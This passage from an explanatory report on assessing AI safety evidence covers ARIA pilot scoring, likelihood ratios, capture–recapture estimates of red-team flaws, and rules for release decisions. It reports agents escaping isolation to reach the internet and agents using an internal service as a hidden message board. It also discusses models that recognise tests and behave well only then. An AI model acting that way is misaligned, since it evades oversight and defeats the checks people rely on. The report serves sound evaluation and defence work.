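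During research, OpenAI's argument relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because the company does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. At release, the argument relies more on that training, on classifiers that block dangerous requests, and on later investigation of suspicious users.

An incident in September supported one claim about OpenAI's security and counted against two others. An agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot, which refuted the claim that training runs could not reach the internet. Monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, which supports the claim that OpenAI would notice. But the job ran for another two and a half hours, so the claim that OpenAI could stop such behaviour quickly looked weak. The company has since added two independent layers of blocking,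 and a central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It matters more that monitoring now stops a job automatically when it detects a connection, because the central control doesn't help while people are still deciding whether to use it.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST, the US government's standards agency, has tried to combine several kinds of test into one score. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations and three scenarios: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals around someone's diet, and planning a trip with accurate information. The spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, which made it safe to involve the public. But developers train models much more heavily to protect weapons information than plot twists, so the spoiler results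 may not apply to dangerous information.

In NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document*, model testing confirms claimed capabilities, red teaming tries to induce failures, and field testing examines what happens in regular use. Model testing in the pilot used a short script of three prompts for the TV scenario, eight for meals and five for travel. Field testing is the closest of the three to deployment records, although the participants know they are in a study. *Reality Check* (2025) describes it as observing people over several sessions in semi-controlled conditions. When field testing runs alongside the other two, NIST expects it to show what content people encountered, and how often and for whom that content did harm or good.

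Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations, and the red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires. The annotators often found the work difficult. According to NIST (2025), they answered that they could not tell in 111 (15%) of the 741 uncalibrated judgements on whether a guardrail had failed.

In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) combined the pilot's results by converting every label and answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, and grouping them in a tree. The score for each of the three types of test is an average, and the overall score is the highest of the three. People supplied all the labels, without a model judge. The last column below is a plain average, added for comparison.

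| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall (highest) | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
| B, TV spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

These scores measure whether an application did its job reliably, not how secure it was. Readers also can't use them to rank the applications, because each had a different task and the scores have no error bars.

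Application C's results disagree sharply. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not resemble real use. Annotators answered the same five questions about the scripted and the field-test conversations, and their scores averaged 6.30 for the script and 2.84 for the field tests. Problems that users missed can't explain most of the gap, since the annotators also found far fewer problems in the field tests. The gap could still come from the script, the application's handling of it, or chance. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores come from small samples. Those scores determine application C's result because the overall score is the highest of the three.

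Application B shows a disagreement within one type of test. Field testers' answers about whether they had seen spoilers scored 0.0, the lowest possible risk, while annotators gave guardrail failures in the field tests a score of 3.26. This may be partly because someone who hasn't watched a series can't always recognise a spoiler. The annotators also counted a broader category, because NIST's definition of a guardrail failure includes withholding permitted information. And the pilot summarised field testers' answers by their median, so the score could be 0.0 even if almost half of them had seen spoilers. A median is a poor choice for a security test, where a failure that affects one user in ten may be the most important result.

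### Updating the odds

ARIA's scores don't give the probability that a system is unsafe. Likelihood ratios can, if the assessor is willing to estimate them. Suppose "unsafe" means that skilled attackers succeed more often than the developer's limit allows, and the assessor starts from even odds. The system then passes an automated test with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and a human audit with a ratio of 0.5, and survives an adaptive campaign with a ratio of 0.2. If the three results are independent,

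odds = 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05

and the probability that the system is unsafe is 0.05 / 1.05, or 4.8%.

If the auditors only reread the responses that the judge had already graded, an unsafe system that passed the automated test because its prompts were too easy would probably pass the audit too. The assessor therefore needs the audit's likelihood ratio given that the system already passed the test. If that ratio is 0.9, as it might be, the odds that the system is unsafe are 0.09 and the probability is 8.3%.

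After release, investigators confirm a serious failure that is 20 times as likely in an unsafe system as in a safe one. This raises the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of 20, to 1.8.

| Evidence so far | Probability unsafe, audit of fresh responses | Probability unsafe, audit of the same responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Automated test passed | 33% | 33% |
| Human audit passed | 20% | 31% |
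| Adaptive campaign survived | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Failure confirmed in deployment | 50% | 64% |

Nobody has measured these ratios, so the 64% is no more reliable than the guesses behind it. With a ratio of 5 for the deployment failure, the final figure would be 31%, and with a ratio of 100 it would be 90%. Starting from a 20% probability instead of 50% would also give 31%. The ratio for a failure also depends on how much use the system gets. Even an acceptably safe system may produce one serious failure in ten million conversations, so finding one among that many would be weak evidence.

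The structure of the calculation shows that rereading the same responses added very little, and that the final result depends much more on the ratio for the deployment failure than on the type of audit. So the assessor's next day is better spent finding out how the failure happened than debating the audit.

There is a limit to what more testing can show. Kaur points out that if a target model infers that it is being tested and adopts one strategy throughout, all the results depend on that single decision and together can provide no more information than it does. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of recognising every test and behaving well in all of them. It will then pass any number of tests at least 20% of the time, so the combined likelihood ratio of those passes can't fall below 0.2. If the odds start even, the probability that the model is unsafe can't fall below about 17%, however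 many tests it passes. Only evidence that the model can't recognise as a test would lower that probability further.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. The method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate how many security flaws a system has if two teams search it separately.

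Suppose one team confirms 60 flaws and the other 50, with 20 in common. The second team found 20 of the first team's 60, or a third. If it is equally good at finding all the other flaws, its 50 are a third of the total:

total ≈ (60 × 50) / 20 = 150

The teams found 90 different flaws between them (60 + 50 − 20), which leaves about 60 that neither found. Accounting only for chance, an approximate 95% interval for the total number of flaws is 110 to 185, so the number neither team found could be anywhere from 20 to 95.

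A bigger problem is that the teams may search alike. Suppose there are 150 flaws, but both teams start from the same list of known jailbreaks, so they find 40 of the same flaws instead of 20. The formula then gives 60 × 50 / 40, or 75. Since the teams found 70 different flaws, only five seem to remain undiscovered, when 80 actually do. Flaws that neither team could find, such as those in a language nobody on either team speaks, do not affect the estimate. The estimate is better read as a minimum for the number of flaws.

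The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one team concentrates on malware and the other on fraud, because few of the flaws they find will match. It also happens if the teams describe the same flaw in different words and the organisers count it twice.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an exercise with a suitable design. In October 2024, Humane Intelligence and a US government partner recruited red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot and split them into two teams, which attacked office software that used AI. Organisers could apply the formula to such an exercise if the teams kept separate records. But top scorers from the same contest may well favour the same methods, which would make the estimate too low.

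A third team with different methods can test for this. If there are 150 flaws and 90 are known, about 60% of the flaws it finds should already be on the list. If it confirms 30 flaws and only ten are on the list, the estimated total rises to 90 × 30 / 10, or 270. The estimate doesn't measure severity, and one unseen flaw could do more harm than all the others combined.

### When the sources disagree

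Two results that seem to conflict may concern different claims. If they concern the same claim, the disagreement usually helps locate the error, and a check that takes fairly little effort can often narrow down where it is.

**If the ASR is low but adaptive attacks succeed**, the test prompts may not include anything like the successful attacks, the judge may miss this kind of harm, or the red team may have had more time or access than the threat model allows. The tester should first give the red team's successful responses to the judge. If the judge passes them, it may have missed the same kind of harm in the original test, so people should read some of the responses it passed there. If it flags them, the judge is probably fine and the prompts were too narrow.

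The tester should then repeat the attack on the live product under the conditions in the threat model. An attack that takes 500 attempts may fail if the company closes accounts after 20. If the attack still works, the claim about skilled attackers is false no matter how low the ASR is, but the claim about casual users may still be true. Any test of a fix should use variations of the attack that the developer hasn't seen, as Apollo Research's retest of auto mode did.

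When the ASR is high but people reject most of the flagged responses, the judge may be raising false alarms, or the people and the judge may be using different definitions. People may also be missing a danger that they lack the expertise to see. The tester can next sort a sample of the rejected flags by the reason for rejection. If most are refusals that the judge misclassified, the tester can correct the ASR or replace the judge. If most are answers in which the model tried to help but got the details wrong, neither the people nor the judge made a mistake, and whether such answers count depends on how the claim is worded.

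If the remaining cases are technical, a specialist should read them without seeing either verdict. People should also label some of the responses the judge passed.

If the tests find no problems but incidents occur in deployment, the live product may differ from the tested version, the tests may have left out the kind of attack or task involved, the model may have recognised the tests, or the failure may be rare. The tester should replay the incident several times on both the tested version and the live product.

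When only the live product fails, the cause is probably its configuration, such as its tools, permissions or standing instructions. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another wrote files to an internal software service and used it as a message board. They also reached the internet through it. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed the message board.

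In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) ran 33,924 simulated games in which three AI agents chose how much to contribute to a shared target. If they fell short, a rule determined which of them the game eliminated. For each of the seven models tested, changing only this rule altered the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points. The safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro was the most dangerous for four of the other models, so a developer that changes the model but keeps the rules needs to test again. These are stylised games and the percentages won't carry over to a real product, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a system is safe because its model passed a safety test.

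If both versions fail the replay, the test set was too narrow. If neither fails, the tester should remove anything that might reveal the replay as a test and run it many more times. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would be missed by 99% of 1,000-prompt tests, but would cause about 100 incidents in ten million conversations. In that case the test result and the incident record are both accurate, and the developer has to decide whether 100 incidents are acceptable.

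### Averages, worst results and rules fixed in advance

Averaging the test scores makes the decision to release a system less sensitive to an error in any one test. This is sensible for repeated measurements of the same thing, such as several runs of one attack, but it works badly when the tests check different claims. If nine tests give a risk score of 0 and a red team that breaks the system gives it a 10, the average is 1. Adding ten easy tests that also score 0 halves the average to 0.5, so a developer could make a broken system look safer by testing it on things it does well. Kaur also shows that no way of rescoring or combining results can add to the evidence they contain.

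Judging a system by its worst result suits security better, because attackers look for the weakest point. But it also means the least reliable test can determine the verdict. If a secure system has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each of ten independent tests, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Developers that run more tests will look worse, which discourages testing. Both problems shrink if only confirmed failures count, meaning failures that people have checked and reproduced under the conditions in the threat model. The worst confirmed result should then determine the verdict on each claim. A poor result from an eight-prompt script like ARIA's would lead to a larger test before it determined the overall score.

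Fixing the rules in advance makes it harder for a company to find reasons to release a system it has already announced. METR's list of common elements includes conditions for halting development and set times for evaluations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI won't deploy models that reach its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. Models that reach the higher "Critical" threshold also need safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that, after further tests, the company judged its Astra model to have met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra was the first OpenAI model to do so, and the company said this required stronger safeguards.

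However, the rules leave a lot to judgment. They set no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", and OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that applies the framework, though a board committee oversees their decisions. Fixed rules also go out of date quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had admitted its safety rules were out of date and was rewriting them, after an unreleased model gained access to outside systems during a test. A company could have followed the old rules exactly and still been unprepared for such an incident.

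Having rules and revising them openly is still better than deciding each case from scratch. The rules should cover conflicting evidence as well as single scores. For the chatbot, they might require a human audit within a week if the ASR exceeds the limit. A reproduced attack within the threat model might block release until the fix withstands variations the developer hasn't seen, and a confirmed incident might reopen every claim it contradicts. If the company later relaxes a rule, it should publish the reason and apply the change only to systems it has not yet tested.
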